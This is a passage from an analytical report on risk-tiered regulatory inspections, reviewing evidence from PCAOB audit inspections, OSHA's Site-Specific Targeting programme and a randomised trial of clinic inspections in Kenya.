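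The chain is also weak. Its three standardised coefficients are 0.292, 0.265 and 0.142, which multiply to an indirect effect of about 0.01. The direct link from inspection to poor decisions on the safer client is 0.116, about ten times as large. Bhaskar describes the anxiety route as full mediation because the direct link was not statistically significant, but anxiety accounts for only a small part of the estimated effect.

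Students rated their nerves after 20 rounds in which some had lost a lot of money, so it's also possible that poor decisions made them nervous. Bhaskar found the same pattern after allowing for each student's total earnings, bankruptcy, and past success at getting away with wrong approvals, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

The students' accounts of their strategies are more encouraging for the theory. Two coders who did not know each student's group checked whether the student reported following the signals. In the inspected group only, students who were more nervous were more likely to describe a worse strategy for the safer client, but not for the riskier one. An explanation based on general nervousness would not predict that pattern.

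Bhaskar also ran a version with 42 people and a limit of seven units of effort instead of six. Inspection no longer raised effort more on the riskier client than on the safer one, and it no longer worsened decisions on the safer one. This fits the idea that inspection does harm only when auditors are already stretched. Students in a pilot with no limit and no inspections used 7.1 units on average, so only the limit of six was tight. But a study of 42 people could easily miss a moderate effect, especially when warnings about the safer client are rare.

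If this explanation is right, the damage depends on overwork, and firms could reduce the damage by giving audit teams more time. Real auditors plausibly face tight limits on their time, since they do much of their work in a busy season around the end of the financial year. They also face much larger penalties than the students did, although most clients of the largest firms are far less likely to be inspected than the riskier client in the experiment, which had a 47.5% chance.

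Bhaskar compared targeted inspections with no inspections, so the experiment doesn't show whether the safer client suffered from the targeting or from the general pressure of being inspected. Adding a third group, with the same number of reviews split evenly between the clients, would have separated the two effects. Bhaskar suggests that random selection might help because auditors could not shift their attention to the likely targets, but warns that it could also make them more anxious because they would have no way to manage the risk.

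The mechanism applies most directly to organisations that do both closely watched and lightly watched work, such as an AI developer with several models. Fear of inspection could still affect judgement at a small firm with no closely watched work, but Bhaskar's experiment does not test that. The same question arises for English schools.

### Real audits that inspectors did not choose

Daniel Aobdia, another accounting researcher, studied real audits while working at the PCAOB for two years. He used its confidential inspection records for 2003–13 and data on the hours that the eight largest firms spent on each audit from 2008 to 2013. His paper *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process* shows that the effects of an inspection can spread well beyond the audit inspected.

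When inspectors found a serious deficiency, the firm spent 9% more hours on that client the next year than on uninspected audits. Partners, the most senior auditors, spent 20% more. Two years later the client had fewer restatements, which suggests the extra hours improved the audit.

Auditors also spent more hours on uninspected clients if inspectors had criticised another audit by the same office or partner. This is a good spillover, and the opposite of what would happen if the firm moved its staff to the criticised client. The 9% figure may therefore be too low, because some of the uninspected audits in the comparison had also received extra hours.

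Aobdia's result is compatible with Bhaskar's. The auditors in Aobdia's study were reacting to criticism they had already received, while the students in Bhaskar's were mostly reacting to the chance of a future inspection. A partner who learns that the team's methods are inadequate has a reason to fix them for every client, but a partner who only expects an inspection of one client does not.

The evidence on expected inspections looks more like Bhaskar's results. In *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?*, Aobdia and Petacchi studied the inspections that large accounting firms carry out on their own work. Partners could predict when an inspection would come and which of their audits it would cover, and their teams concentrated effort on that audit. The teams may have done this by working longer hours overall, much as Bhaskar's students used effort they would otherwise have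 left unused, so the finding alone does not show that other clients' audits suffered.

When inspectors found no serious deficiency in an audit, the quality of that client's audit fell the next year and the hours spent on it fell the year after, Kellogg Insight reports. 72% of inspected audits passed in this way. Aobdia suggests that auditors relax because a pass makes another inspection of the same client less likely the following year. They may also conclude that they had been doing more work than necessary.

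This is close to what Harrington's model predicts when a firm passes an inspection and returns to the lower tier. But audit firms that specialised in the client's industry kept up their hours and quality after a pass, perhaps because clients chose them for better work. Aobdia believes that PCAOB inspections do more good than harm, partly because audit firms have far more clients than inspectors look at.

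Some risky clients may also move to audit firms below the threshold. After a serious deficiency, large firms became more likely to drop difficult clients, such as ones that refused to hand over information. A dropped client might turn to a smaller firm that the PCAOB inspects only every three years. Inspectors seem aware of this, given the attention they pay to companies that leave the Big Four.

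### The line at 100 clients

The threshold for the upper tier is 100 listed clients, so a firm can leave that tier only by having fewer of them. Several studies find that firms above the threshold do better audits.

*The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* compares small and midsize audit firms inspected annually with those inspected every three years. It found significantly higher audit quality, and higher fees, at the firms inspected annually. The pattern held when the researchers matched similar clients and when they looked at firms that had moved from three-yearly to annual inspection. *Audit quality following the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's operation*, which covers US companies from 1999 to 2012, also found that annual inspections improved audit quality more than less frequent ones. It measured quality by discretionary accruals, the part of reported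 profit that depends most on managers' judgement.

Firms that crossed the line are the most useful to study, because each can be compared with itself before and after. But a firm that grows past 100 listed clients has probably also hired staff and improved its systems, and either change could explain better audits. A comparison between the tiers also cannot show whether annual inspection improved the firms above the line or less frequent inspection allowed those below it to get worse.

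Deficiency rates suggest that inspection frequency matters less than the type of firm. In 2024, inspectors found serious deficiencies in 52% of the audits they reviewed at annually inspected firms outside the big international networks, and in 61% at firms outside those networks on the three-year schedule. But at network members on the three-year schedule, the rate was 26%, the same as at the six large US firms that the PCAOB inspects every year. Inspectors chose the audits partly for their risk, so even the gap between 52% and 61% may reflect which audits they picked.

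A regression discontinuity at 100 clients would be more convincing in principle, but there are too few firms. Only eight of the 14 firms above the line in 2024 were outside the big networks, and some of those may have had far more than 100 clients. The small number of firms would also make bunching just below the line hard to detect. A firm with exactly 100 listed clients has a motive to turn away the next one, since accepting it could mean three times as many inspections. Whether it would do so depends on how much of the extra cost it could pass on to clients, and the higher fees above the line suggest that clients pay at least part of it.

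For audit firms below the threshold, the timing of inspections creates another kind of lower tier. A firm on the three-year schedule can expect some years without a visit. When inspectors arrive, they can choose any audit since the last visit but generally prefer the most recent ones. *The impact of the PCAOB triennial inspection process* (2021) sets out the theory that auditors therefore do better work in inspection years and worse work in between. An audit from a year without an inspection would then resemble an audit of Bhaskar's safer client, even if the company is risky.

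### Random selection

Bhaskar and Aobdia see random selection as a possible remedy, and the PCAOB has selected some audits randomly since about 2017. In 2024 its inspectors chose some audits for their risk and others by methods meant to be unpredictable, including random selection. The PCAOB still described using both approaches in its procedures for 2026.

When inspectors pick some audits at random, no client is completely safe from inspection. How much this changes an auditor's behaviour depends on the odds. Suppose a firm has 1,000 audits, and inspectors choose 40 for their risk and 10 at random. A client that would never be chosen for its risk then has about a 1% chance of inspection. That is close to zero for an auditor who cares only about fines, but it may matter more to a partner who worries about a public failure.

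Random selection also lets a regulator measure the quality of low-risk audits, which may be its more valuable use. Without it, the regulator mostly sees the audits that auditors expected it to inspect. In 2016 Jeanette Franzel, then a member of the PCAOB's board, noted that some people expected low-risk audits to have fewer deficiencies because the work is simpler, while others expected more because firms give it less attention. Inspectors could settle this by comparing randomly chosen low-risk audits with high-risk ones, and could also track whether the quality of low-risk audits changes over time.

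### The inspection programme in 2026

That blind spot makes the latest results hard to interpret. In August 2026 the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in 8% of the Big Four audits it had inspected in 2025, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023. The next two largest firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33% (Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*).

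CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) argues that the firms are unlikely to have improved so quickly. It puts the odds that chance alone produced the fall from 20% to 8% at 1 in 14,000, and calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the board's members. The post suggests that the new board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings, but describes this as speculation because the process is confidential.

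Auditors may also have become better at predicting which audits inspectors would choose. The deficiency rate could then fall even if the firm's other audits stayed the same or got worse. Results for randomly chosen audits would help to distinguish this from a general improvement. PCAOB staff published an update on the 2025 inspections in October, and CPA Practice Advisor (2026) reported that the update showed continued improvement across a broad range of firms.

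The SEC (2026) approved a PCAOB budget of $362.1 million for the year, a cut of 9.4%. The board's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, plans to have inspectors concentrate on each firm's quality controls, meaning its procedures for training staff, supervising audits and catching errors. CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections* reports that Logothetis said in a June speech that inspectors currently judge a firm's whole system from a small "non-statistical sample of audits" and do little direct testing of the system. In an earlier speech, *Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at Forum for Auditors of Small Businesses*, Logothetis described reviews of individual audits as a way to validate the work on quality controls rather than as its core.

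The new approach relies on QC 1000, a standard that requires firms to design quality controls and report on them to the PCAOB every year. According to Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*, the SEC approved the PCAOB's amendments to QC 1000 on 2 November 2026, and the standard takes effect on 15 December. The PCAOB is still redesigning its inspections. An outside council has been advising on the redesign since the summer, and the board approved a strategic plan for 2026–2030 on 19 November, according to the PCAOB's *All Updates and News Releases* (2026).

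Better quality controls could help the clients that inspectors rarely choose, because a firm's training and supervision affect all of its audits. Aobdia's data offer some support for this, since audit quality improved most when inspectors criticised the firm's overall controls as well as a particular audit. But a firm with good controls on paper can still do careless work, and inspectors who reviewed fewer audits would have fewer chances to notice it.

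Another of Logothetis's proposals could make low-risk clients easier to neglect. In April, Logothetis suggested that inspectors use each firm's own risk assessments to identify clients that need more scrutiny, which could mean inspecting more audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). Firms know their clients well, so their assessments may be more accurate than a list of conspicuous events. But a partner who has seen the firm's risk ratings would know a good deal about where inspectors will look, and could make an inspection less likely by giving a client a lower rating.

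## Workplace safety inspections in the United States

Employers in OSHA's main targeting programme had much less information for predicting inspections than audit partners, who can often guess which clients inspectors will choose, because OSHA set its injury-rate threshold after employers had reported their rates. OSHA also chose among high-rate workplaces by lottery, so researchers can estimate the effects of an inspection with more confidence than in most fields.

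### How Site-Specific Targeting worked

OSHA ran the Site-Specific Targeting programme from 1999 to 2014. OSHA had previously aimed its planned inspections at dangerous industries, and inspectors often arrived at workplaces that were fairly safe. To find the dangerous workplaces, it began surveying 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces a year, most with at least 40 employees, in industries with high injury rates.

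OSHA had two injury rates per 100 full-time workers, both based on employers' own reports. The DART rate (days away, restricted or transferred) counts injuries that led to time off, lighter duties or a different job. The days-away rate counts only those that led to time off, which most of the researchers call serious injuries.

Johnson and colleagues explain that each year OSHA put the roughly 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 or so on a secondary list. Workplaces with slightly lower rates got only a warning letter. In 2008, OSHA applied the cut-offs to injuries from 2006.

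| Tier | DART rate | Days-away rate | What OSHA did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary list | 11 or more | or 9 or more | Sent a letter and inspected these first |
| Secondary list | 7 to 11 | or 5 to 9 | Sent a letter and inspected these if the local office finished its primary list |
| Letter only | 5.4 to 7 | under 5 | Sent a letter |
| None | under 5.4 | under 5 | Nothing |

Suppose a factory with 40 full-time workers had five injuries in 2006 that all led to lighter duties but no time off. Its DART rate is 12.5, so it goes on the primary list. With four such injuries it goes on the secondary list, and with two it gets no letter. But if four injured workers stay home instead of taking lighter duties, the days-away rate is 10 and the factory goes on the primary list.

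The tiers were therefore based on conduct, but luck also had a large effect on which tier a workplace fell into. Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, report that workplaces above the primary DART cut-off averaged a DART rate of 19.1 in the year OSHA used to classify them and 9.5 four years later. Inspectors visited fewer than a third of them under the programme, so most of the fall must have other causes. Injury rates were falling overall, and an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more normal one.

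OSHA's 81 local offices rarely had enough inspectors to visit every workplace on a list. Each office entered the number of workplaces it could inspect, and OSHA's software picked that many at random from the office's primary list. An office that finished the primary list drew from the secondary list in the same way. Employers did not learn that they were on a list until an inspector arrived.

In an average inspection cycle, about 30% of workplaces above the primary DART cut-off had a planned inspection, compared with 5% of those below it. Unplanned inspections, which follow accidents, complaints and referrals, reached another 6% of workplaces above the cut-off and 4% of those below it. Workplaces below the cut-off were therefore almost as likely to be inspected after an accident, complaint or referral as through the targeting programme.

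### The effect on inspected workplaces

In an early summary of the lottery trial, Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, reported a much smaller effect than the 9% reduction in serious injuries that Johnson and colleagues later published. Being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years, and actually being inspected reduced them by 4%, or 0.8 injuries. Arnold Ventures called the result (p = 0.07) highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence.

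The two estimates start from almost the same result but adjust differently for workplaces where inspections did not follow the lottery outcome. In the published version, workplaces selected for inspection had about 3.5% fewer serious injuries than those not selected. The early estimate divided a 3% reduction by 0.8, because about 80% of selected workplaces had an inspection, and got 4%. But inspectors also visited many unselected workplaces later, often because those workplaces were on another year's list. By the fourth year after the lottery, inspectors had visited 78% of selected workplaces and 28% of unselected ones.

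The lottery therefore changed a workplace's chance of inspection by only about 50 percentage points. Dividing 3.5% by 0.5 gives 7%, which explains most of the gap. The rest is probably due to how the published model accounts for the timing of inspections, since most inspections of workplaces that lost the lottery came later.

The larger figure is the better estimate, but the evidence for it is not much stronger than before. The 3.5% effect has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, which implies a p-value of about 0.04. All workplaces in both groups of the trial were on OSHA's lists, so the trial alone provides no evidence about workplaces below the threshold.

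### Workplaces just above and just below the cut-offs

In a 2019 journal article, Li and Singleton compared workplaces on either side of the primary cut-off. Crossing it raised the chance of a planned inspection by about 23 percentage points. They estimated that an inspection lowered the DART rate by 1.8 injuries per 100 workers, or about 20%, in the first calendar year after the inspection cycle. They found no effect one and two years later, but those samples were smaller and could not rule out a moderate effect.

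The estimated effect was also smaller, and not statistically significant, when they counted only the worst injuries, those that kept people off work. They raise the possibility that inspections made some injuries less severe, so that workers who would have needed lighter duties needed only medical treatment.

Johnson and colleagues ran a similar comparison and did find about 7% fewer days-away injuries in the following year at workplaces just above the cut-offs (p = 0.02). At the primary cut-off, this implies a reduction of roughly 22% per inspection, more than twice their trial estimate. The estimates could differ because the comparison covers a single year or because it includes only workplaces near the cut-offs.

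Such comparisons can mislead if the scheme also affects workplaces just below the line. Johnson and colleagues tested for part of this problem by looking only at workplaces that lost the lottery or were never in it. Those just above the line had faced a much higher chance of inspection than those just below, but hardly any on either side were inspected. If the threat of inspection made managers more careful, workplaces just above the line should have had fewer injuries than those just below.

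The estimated difference in serious injuries between workplaces just above and just below the primary cut-off was zero, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. The most precise test covered about 12,000 workplaces near the secondary cut-off, in areas where the local office never started its secondary list. Injuries there were 2% higher just above the cut-off than just below it, with a standard error of 3 percentage points.

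These results make a large threat effect at the cut-off unlikely, but a change of a few per cent in either direction could have gone undetected. The test would also miss any change that was the same on both sides of the cut-off, such as a loss of care among all employers who thought an inspection unlikely.

More importantly, employers probably didn't know which side of the cut-off they were on. OSHA calculated the cut-offs from rates that employers had already reported, and usually changed them from year to year. A manager in 2006 could not have known that a DART rate of 11 would matter in 2008. The absence of a threat effect is therefore weak evidence about how organisations respond to a fixed threshold that they know well in advance.

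### Other sites of the same firm

An inspection can also affect workplaces that inspectors do not visit. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017), in *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*, used the lottery to measure this. They calculated how many of a firm's sites the lottery would choose on average. If a firm has one site on a list from which the local office draws 25% and another on a list from which it draws 75%, the expected number is one. The lottery may actually pick neither, one or both, and the researchers used only this chance variation to measure the effect.

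One more inspection of a site reduced the rate of serious injuries at the firm's other sites by 2.2% over the next four years. The reduction was 7.7% at sites in the same OSHA region (there are ten). It was 12.5% at sites under the same local office, but that estimate was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Sites in the same industry as the inspected one did not benefit more than sites in other industries.

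This is good evidence of general deterrence, or at least of learning, inside firms. Head office may respond to a bad inspection by changing safety procedures everywhere, partly because OSHA can cite a firm for a repeat violation if it breaks the same standard at another site within three years. From 2003, OSHA also gave a firm's other sites priority for inspection after a sufficiently grave violation at one site, so some of these sites may have improved because their own chance of a visit went up.

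Most of the sites were probably below the high-risk threshold. Their days-away rate averaged 2.3, while the 2008 cut-offs were 5 for the secondary list and 9 for the primary. But the sample included every surveyed site in the firms concerned, and the researchers did not estimate the effect separately for sites above and below the cut-offs, so larger improvements at a minority of high-rate sites could account for some of the average improvement.

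Small reductions in injuries can add up when a firm has many sites. Suppose an inspected site has three times the injury rate of the firm's ten other sites, which are all the same size. The 9% reduction at the inspected site prevents about as many injuries as a 2.2% reduction across the other ten. An inspector choosing between two equally dangerous workplaces might therefore prefer the one that belongs to a large firm.

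The researchers found no clear effect across firms. They tried four definitions of a neighbour, from workplaces in the same broad industry and commuting area to those in the same narrow industry and zip code. All four estimates showed slightly fewer injuries, but none was close to statistical significance, though a small effect may exist. The study also could not measure the deterrent effect of having an inspectorate at all, because every workplace in it faced some chance of inspection.

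### Press releases

Firms learned of violations at other firms when OSHA publicised them. In 2009 OSHA standardised its policy of issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to large fines. David Michaels, then head of OSHA, hoped the releases would deter other companies in the same industry and area, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020).

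The cut-off for a press release was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others, and only about 2% of inspections led to fines that high. OSHA sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. In July 2012, for example, it fined a scrap metal recycler in Moline, Illinois, $64,680 and issued a release, and the local paper ran the story the same day.

*Public Safety Announcements* (Johnson, 2014) sets out the design of the study that became *Regulation by Shaming*. It compares workplaces near a firm whose fines fell just above the cut-off for a press release with workplaces near a firm whose fines fell just below it. Firms could not easily control which side they fell on, because inspectors differ in strictness and the fine depends on their judgement of how grave each violation is and how many workers it endangers. OSHA had also not announced the policy, so employers learned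 of it mainly by seeing a press release. The analysis allows for the fact that OSHA publicised some cases below the cut-off that involved unusual violations and missed some above it.

In the published version, Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. At the $3,400 that Arnold Ventures gives as the average cost of a targeted inspection in the 2000s, those inspections would cost about $700,000. Injuries at other workplaces also fell. In the 2014 draft, inspectors who later visited workplaces in the same zip code and broad industry found a third fewer violations and issued about 40% less in fines. These early figures indicate only the approximate size of the effect.

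Johnson did not separate workplaces with high injury rates from those with low ones, so the study has no separate results for the lower tier. Publicity also depends on inspections, because OSHA must find a serious violation before it can announce one.

### Why publicity spread and inspections did not

The simplest explanation is that other firms rarely hear about an ordinary inspection. Head office hears about a visit to one of its own sites, which may be why the effect spread within firms. A competitor across town may never know about the visit, whereas a newspaper story reaches both firms.

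Publicity also adds a cost. In Johnson's model, the expected cost of violating a rule is

chance of inspection × (fine + chance of publicity × cost to reputation)

Suppose a firm has a 1% chance of being inspected and fined $40,000. If it thinks nobody would find out, its expected cost is $400. If it reads about a neighbour's inspection and now thinks a fine would have a 50% chance of leading to a news story that would cost it $1 million, its expected cost rises to $5,400. The neighbour's inspection would not have changed the firm's estimate without the publicity.

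The 2014 results mostly fit this account. The effect was stronger where inspections were more likely and where a bad reputation would do more harm, and it weakened as the policy continued. Johnson concludes in the published paper that employers were mainly trying to avoid costly responses from workers. Publicity could therefore be less effective where workers have little bargaining power or no local newspaper. The American Economic Association notes that unions and local news have both declined.

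Severity can't explain Johnson's result, even if the publicised cases were more serious than the ordinary inspections in the spillover study, because the cases just below the cut-off were almost as serious as those just above it. Serious cases may well deter violations more widely, though. Shimshack and Ward (2005), whom Johnson cites, found that environmental inspections reduced violations across a state if they ended in a fine but had no detectable effect otherwise.

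The formula multiplies publicity by the chance of inspection. Press releases about other employers can therefore strengthen a weak threat of inspection in the lower tier, but they won't deter an employer who is sure that no inspector will come.

### Warning letters

The workplaces that got a letter but were on neither list come closest to organisations that know they are just below a threshold. In the letter, OSHA told them that their injury rate was high, warned of a possible inspection and offered free safety advice. OSHA also put the recipients' names online, where safety consultants and unions could find them.

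There is little evidence that the letters reduced injuries. Li and Singleton estimated that the DART rate was 0.2 injuries per 100 workers higher at workplaces just above the cut-off for receiving a letter than at those just below it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error rules out all but a very small reduction. However, Li and Singleton measured injuries in the first calendar year after the inspection cycle, some time after employers had received their letters, so they would have missed a brief improvement.

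*Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (Peto, Hoesly and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial of letters, but with workplaces whose rates qualified them for the primary or secondary list. The trial found no significant effect of letters on injuries or violations. This trial and a separate comparison at the cut-offs could rule out only very large effects, such as letters reducing the DART rate by more than 22%. Earlier research had suggested a reduction of less than 2%, which a trial of this size had no realistic chance of detecting.

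The trial had other problems. OSHA cancelled its injury survey partway through, so the researchers had to rely on records that inspectors collected during follow-up visits, and those were often missing. About 70% of the workplaces in the letter part of the trial had also received at least one letter in earlier years, so for them the trial tested the effect of another letter, a weaker treatment than a first warning.

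### Workplaces that report low rates

A workplace can also stay off the lists by leaving injuries out of its records. Omitting one injury would move the example factory with 40 workers from the primary list to the secondary. Supervisors can get the same result without falsifying anything if they discourage workers from reporting injuries.

Researchers found no sign that employers adjusted their reported injury rates to get just under the cut-offs. Li and Singleton looked for bunching, as did Johnson and colleagues, and both studies found a smooth distribution of injury rates, as one would expect when employers cannot predict the cut-off precisely. Employers could sometimes have made a good guess, though, because the primary DART cut-off for manufacturing was 14 for four years in a row, covering injuries from 1998 to 2001.

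A lack of bunching just below the threshold is also weak evidence against under-reporting in general. For an employer who wants to avoid inspection but does not know the threshold, the safest choice is to report far fewer injuries than occurred. That employer would appear in the data among the workplaces with the lowest reported injury rates, far from any threshold.

Other evidence on the survey's accuracy is mixed. OSHA audited a random sample of responses and found little misreporting, and a comparison with workers' compensation claims in Minnesota found no systematic under-reporting to the survey. But audits compare the survey with the employer's own log, so they can't detect injuries missing from it. Research on other government surveys has found that employers leave out some injuries and workers do not report others, especially at small firms and when injuries are less serious.

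Inspections could have changed how employers reported injuries, which would distort estimates of the inspections' benefits. An employer might record fewer injuries after a visit to avoid another, or more because the inspector had criticised its records. When Johnson and colleagues excluded every workplace that OSHA had ever cited for poor record-keeping, the effect of being randomly selected for inspection rose slightly, from 3.5% to 4%. This suggests that under-reporting did not cause the result.

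The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) points out that some firms with low injury rates expose workers to dangers that have not yet caused serious harm. Even an accurate injury record reveals little about these dangers, so someone has to look at the workplace to find them.

### The programme in 2026

OSHA revived Site-Specific Targeting in 2018, and the programme now covers workplaces with 20 or more employees outside construction. The current directive, OSHA's *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025), took effect on 20 May 2025 and runs for two years unless OSHA replaces it sooner. It selects workplaces in four ways:

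- those with high DART rates in 2023, with separate cut-offs for manufacturing and other industries
- those whose rates rose each year from 2021 to 2023 and were at least twice the national average in 2022
- a random sample of those that failed to send in their 2023 figures
- a random sample of those that reported low rates, to check whether the figures are accurate

The high-rate list is based on self-reported data, so an employer could avoid it by reporting few or no injuries, or by not replying. The random checks address this weakness. The old programme also included some workplaces with suspiciously low rates and some that had not replied. Under the current directive, inspectors review three years of injury records and inspect the workplace, so they can find dangers as well as missing entries.

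The checks deter false reporting more if OSHA makes more of them, but the directive does not set the size of the low-rate sample. OSHA carried out only 652 inspections under the whole programme between April 2023 and December 2024, or fewer than 400 a year. A workplace that reports a false low rate is therefore very unlikely to be inspected under the programme, although an injured worker may still complain.

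Workplaces just below the high-rate cut-off get even less attention from OSHA's targeting programme. OSHA describes the low-rate checks as covering workplaces with rates "markedly below industry averages", which excludes those only just below the cut-off. The list of workplaces with rising rates includes some of them, and it is a sensible response to Black and Baldwin's worry about low risks that change. But a workplace that sends in its figures and has a steady rate slightly below the cut-off is on none of the four lists.

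## Health clinic inspections in Kenya

In a trial that began in 2016, Kenya's health ministry sent inspectors to score every clinic and used the scores to decide how soon they would return, whereas OSHA targets workplaces using injury figures that employers report. The clinics with the best initial scores seem to have improved at least as much as the others.

### How the scheme worked

Before the reform, Kenya's regulators inspected private clinics separately, each using its own criteria, and did not inspect public clinics. They inspected about 4% of facilities a year, often after a complaint or a serious accident. The ministry and eight regulators asked the World Bank Group to help them design a better system, according to the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine's *Strengthening Regulation for Patient Safety* (2020).

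The new system used one checklist of 471 items, including licences, buildings, equipment, hygiene supplies and medical records. Small clinics skipped the sections on services they did not offer. Inspectors entered their findings on a tablet, which calculated a score as a percentage of the maximum.

| Score | Category | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less, or no valid licence | Non-compliant | Immediate closure |
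| 11–40% | Minimally compliant | Re-inspection in 3 months, and closure if the score is not above 40% by the third inspection |
| 41–60% | Partially compliant | Re-inspection in 6 months, and closure if the score is not above 60% by the third inspection |
| 61–75% | Substantially compliant | Re-inspection in 12 months |
| Above 75% | Fully compliant | Re-inspection in 24 months |

Clinics that score 60% or lower are placed in the higher-risk tier, where inspections are frequent and closure is possible. The rest are in the lower-risk tier. A clinic's tier depends on its money as well as its conduct, because many of the scored items are expensive.

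Hardly any clinics qualified for the lower-risk tier. Before the trial, 66% were minimally compliant, 31% were partially compliant and only 3% scored above 60%. The regulators knew from pilots that few clinics were likely to pass, but they insisted on the high standards.

### The trial

In *Randomized Regulation*, Bedoya, Das and Dolinger (2023) tested the scheme on all 1,348 health facilities they found in three counties. Most of the facilities were small clinics. The researchers grouped them into 273 local markets of at most 4 km in radius and assigned whole markets at random. Inspectors applied the new rules in 186 markets and made almost no inspections in the other 87. In 96 of the inspected markets, they also posted each facility's result on its wall as a letter grade from A to D.

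According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, the researchers expected an inspection at one clinic to affect neighbouring clinics by changing where patients went. Assigning whole markets rather than individual clinics let them capture these effects. It also avoided the problem with comparing organisations just above and just below a threshold, because the comparison group was largely outside the scheme. The researchers found no significant effects on uninspected markets near inspected ones.

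Inspections ran for 13 months, until December 2017. The research team then scored the facilities itself between March and August 2018.

| | Average score without inspections | Gain in percentage points | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All facilities | 35.5% | 5.2 | 0.49 |
| Private | 33.5% | 6.3 | 0.58 |
| Public | 39.8% | 2.8 | 0.31 |

Improvement within facilities that stayed open accounted for 87% of the gain for the average patient, and only 5% came from poor facilities leaving the market. The government closed 24% of private facilities in the inspected markets at some point, but many reopened, often still without a licence.

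Displaying grades had no detectable additional effect on scores. Scores rose by 5.4 points in markets without displayed grades and 4.9 points in markets with them (p = 0.63). In Khayoni's *Can performance scorecards promote community involvement in regulatory enforcement*, most of the patients and community representatives interviewed had not seen or understood the grades. Most health workers said the grades bothered them and motivated them to comply, but the inspections may already have motivated them to do so.

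The researchers also checked whether clinics had shifted effort away from things that did not affect their scores. They watched more than 19,000 interactions between staff and patients, interviewed patients, and collected data on staffing and pay. They found no significant decline or clear improvement in quality on these measures. Before the trial, staff had followed hand-hygiene rules on only 2% of the occasions that called for them. The higher scores therefore reflect better-equipped clinics, and the researchers had no data on whether fewer patients caught infections or died.

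### Gains among the better clinics

Bedoya and colleagues compared the scores of facilities at the same percentile in inspected and uninspected markets. Scores were higher in inspected markets throughout the range, but the gain was larger at the 90th percentile than at the 10th (p = 0.001). The pattern held for private and public facilities. However, a clinic at the 90th percentile after the inspections could have started much lower, so this comparison does not show which clinics improved.

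The researchers used characteristics that the inspections could not have changed to predict each private clinic's chance of being closed by the government. Clinics with a low risk of closure, averaging 11%, improved substantially, gaining 7.6 points, while those with a high risk, averaging 64%, gained 5.5. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.207), so it is not clear that the low-risk clinics improved more.

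The true difference may be larger, because the researchers could measure only clinics that were still open and took part in the final survey. These made up 85% of the low-risk group and 66% of the high-risk group. High-risk clinics that stayed open had probably improved more than those that closed. The government closed only three of the clinics that initially scored above 50%, yet scores in that group rose by 6.9 points.

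The rules still required many of these better clinics to improve more than many of the worse ones. A clinic one standard deviation above the initial average scored about 48%, which meant another inspection in six months. To avoid closure, it had to gain at least 13 points by its third inspection. A clinic that scored 35% needed to gain only 6 points, although it had less time.

Clinics do not seem to have aimed for the cut-offs. Complying with all of the cheapest items would have added 34 points to the average facility's score, taking it well above 60%, but compliance on those items rose by only 3.4 points, compared with 7.4 on mid-priced items and 6.3 on the most expensive. The researchers also found no evidence that scores bunched around the 40% cut-off. Owners may have misunderstood the scoring, or they may have improved for reasons that had little to do with it.

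### Competition between clinics

Bedoya and colleagues think the better private clinics improved to keep their lead over rivals. They draw on a model by Ronnen (1991), in which businesses first choose their quality and then set their prices. Two similar clinics must compete hard on price, so both can earn more if one is basic and cheap and the other is better and more expensive. A minimum standard forces the basic clinic to improve, which makes it a closer rival. The better clinic then has a reason to improve too, even if the standard does not affect it directly.

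Among private clinics in the Kenyan data, each additional percentage point on the checklist was associated with a price about $0.15 higher per visit, adjusted for purchasing power. At that rate, a clinic scoring 50% could charge $3 more than a rival scoring 30%. If inspection raised the rival's score to 36%, the difference would shrink to $2.10 unless the better clinic also improved. This assumes that higher quality caused the higher prices, which the data cannot establish.

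Several findings fit this explanation. The larger gains at the top were clearest in markets with at least 11 facilities, where competition was probably strongest. Private clinics improved more in markets with more public clinics. Clinics also improved more on infrastructure and medium-cost supplies than on written procedures, which were less strongly linked to higher prices.

This explanation fits public clinics less well, because the government sets their prices and many cannot keep the fees they collect. Yet they too gained more at the top of the range. Bedoya and colleagues suggest that inspection reports gave county politicians independent evidence of what public clinics needed. That could explain why public clinics improved, but not why the largest gains were at the top.

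The trial cannot separate the effect of a rival's inspection from the effect of a clinic's own, because inspectors visited nearly every clinic in the inspected markets. A better test would be to inspect only the worst clinics in some markets and measure what happens to neighbouring clinics, which would also be closer to how most tiered schemes work.

If competition does lead better performers to improve too, it should do so mainly where customers can judge quality and choose accordingly. Patients can see whether a clinic uses a new needle. A factory's customers can rarely tell how safe its workers are, which may be one reason OSHA inspections had no clear effect on neighbouring firms.

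### Other reasons the better clinics might have improved

A simpler explanation is that the better clinics felt threatened too. Inspectors visited about 95% of the clinics still open in the inspected markets, and 97% of all facilities had started with scores low enough for some sanction. Firms in Harrington's model know their chances of inspection and punishment. Kenyan owners had no experience of the new system, so they may have spent money to avoid a closure that was never likely. Bedoya and colleagues acknowledge this and call their conclusions about the mechanism speculative.

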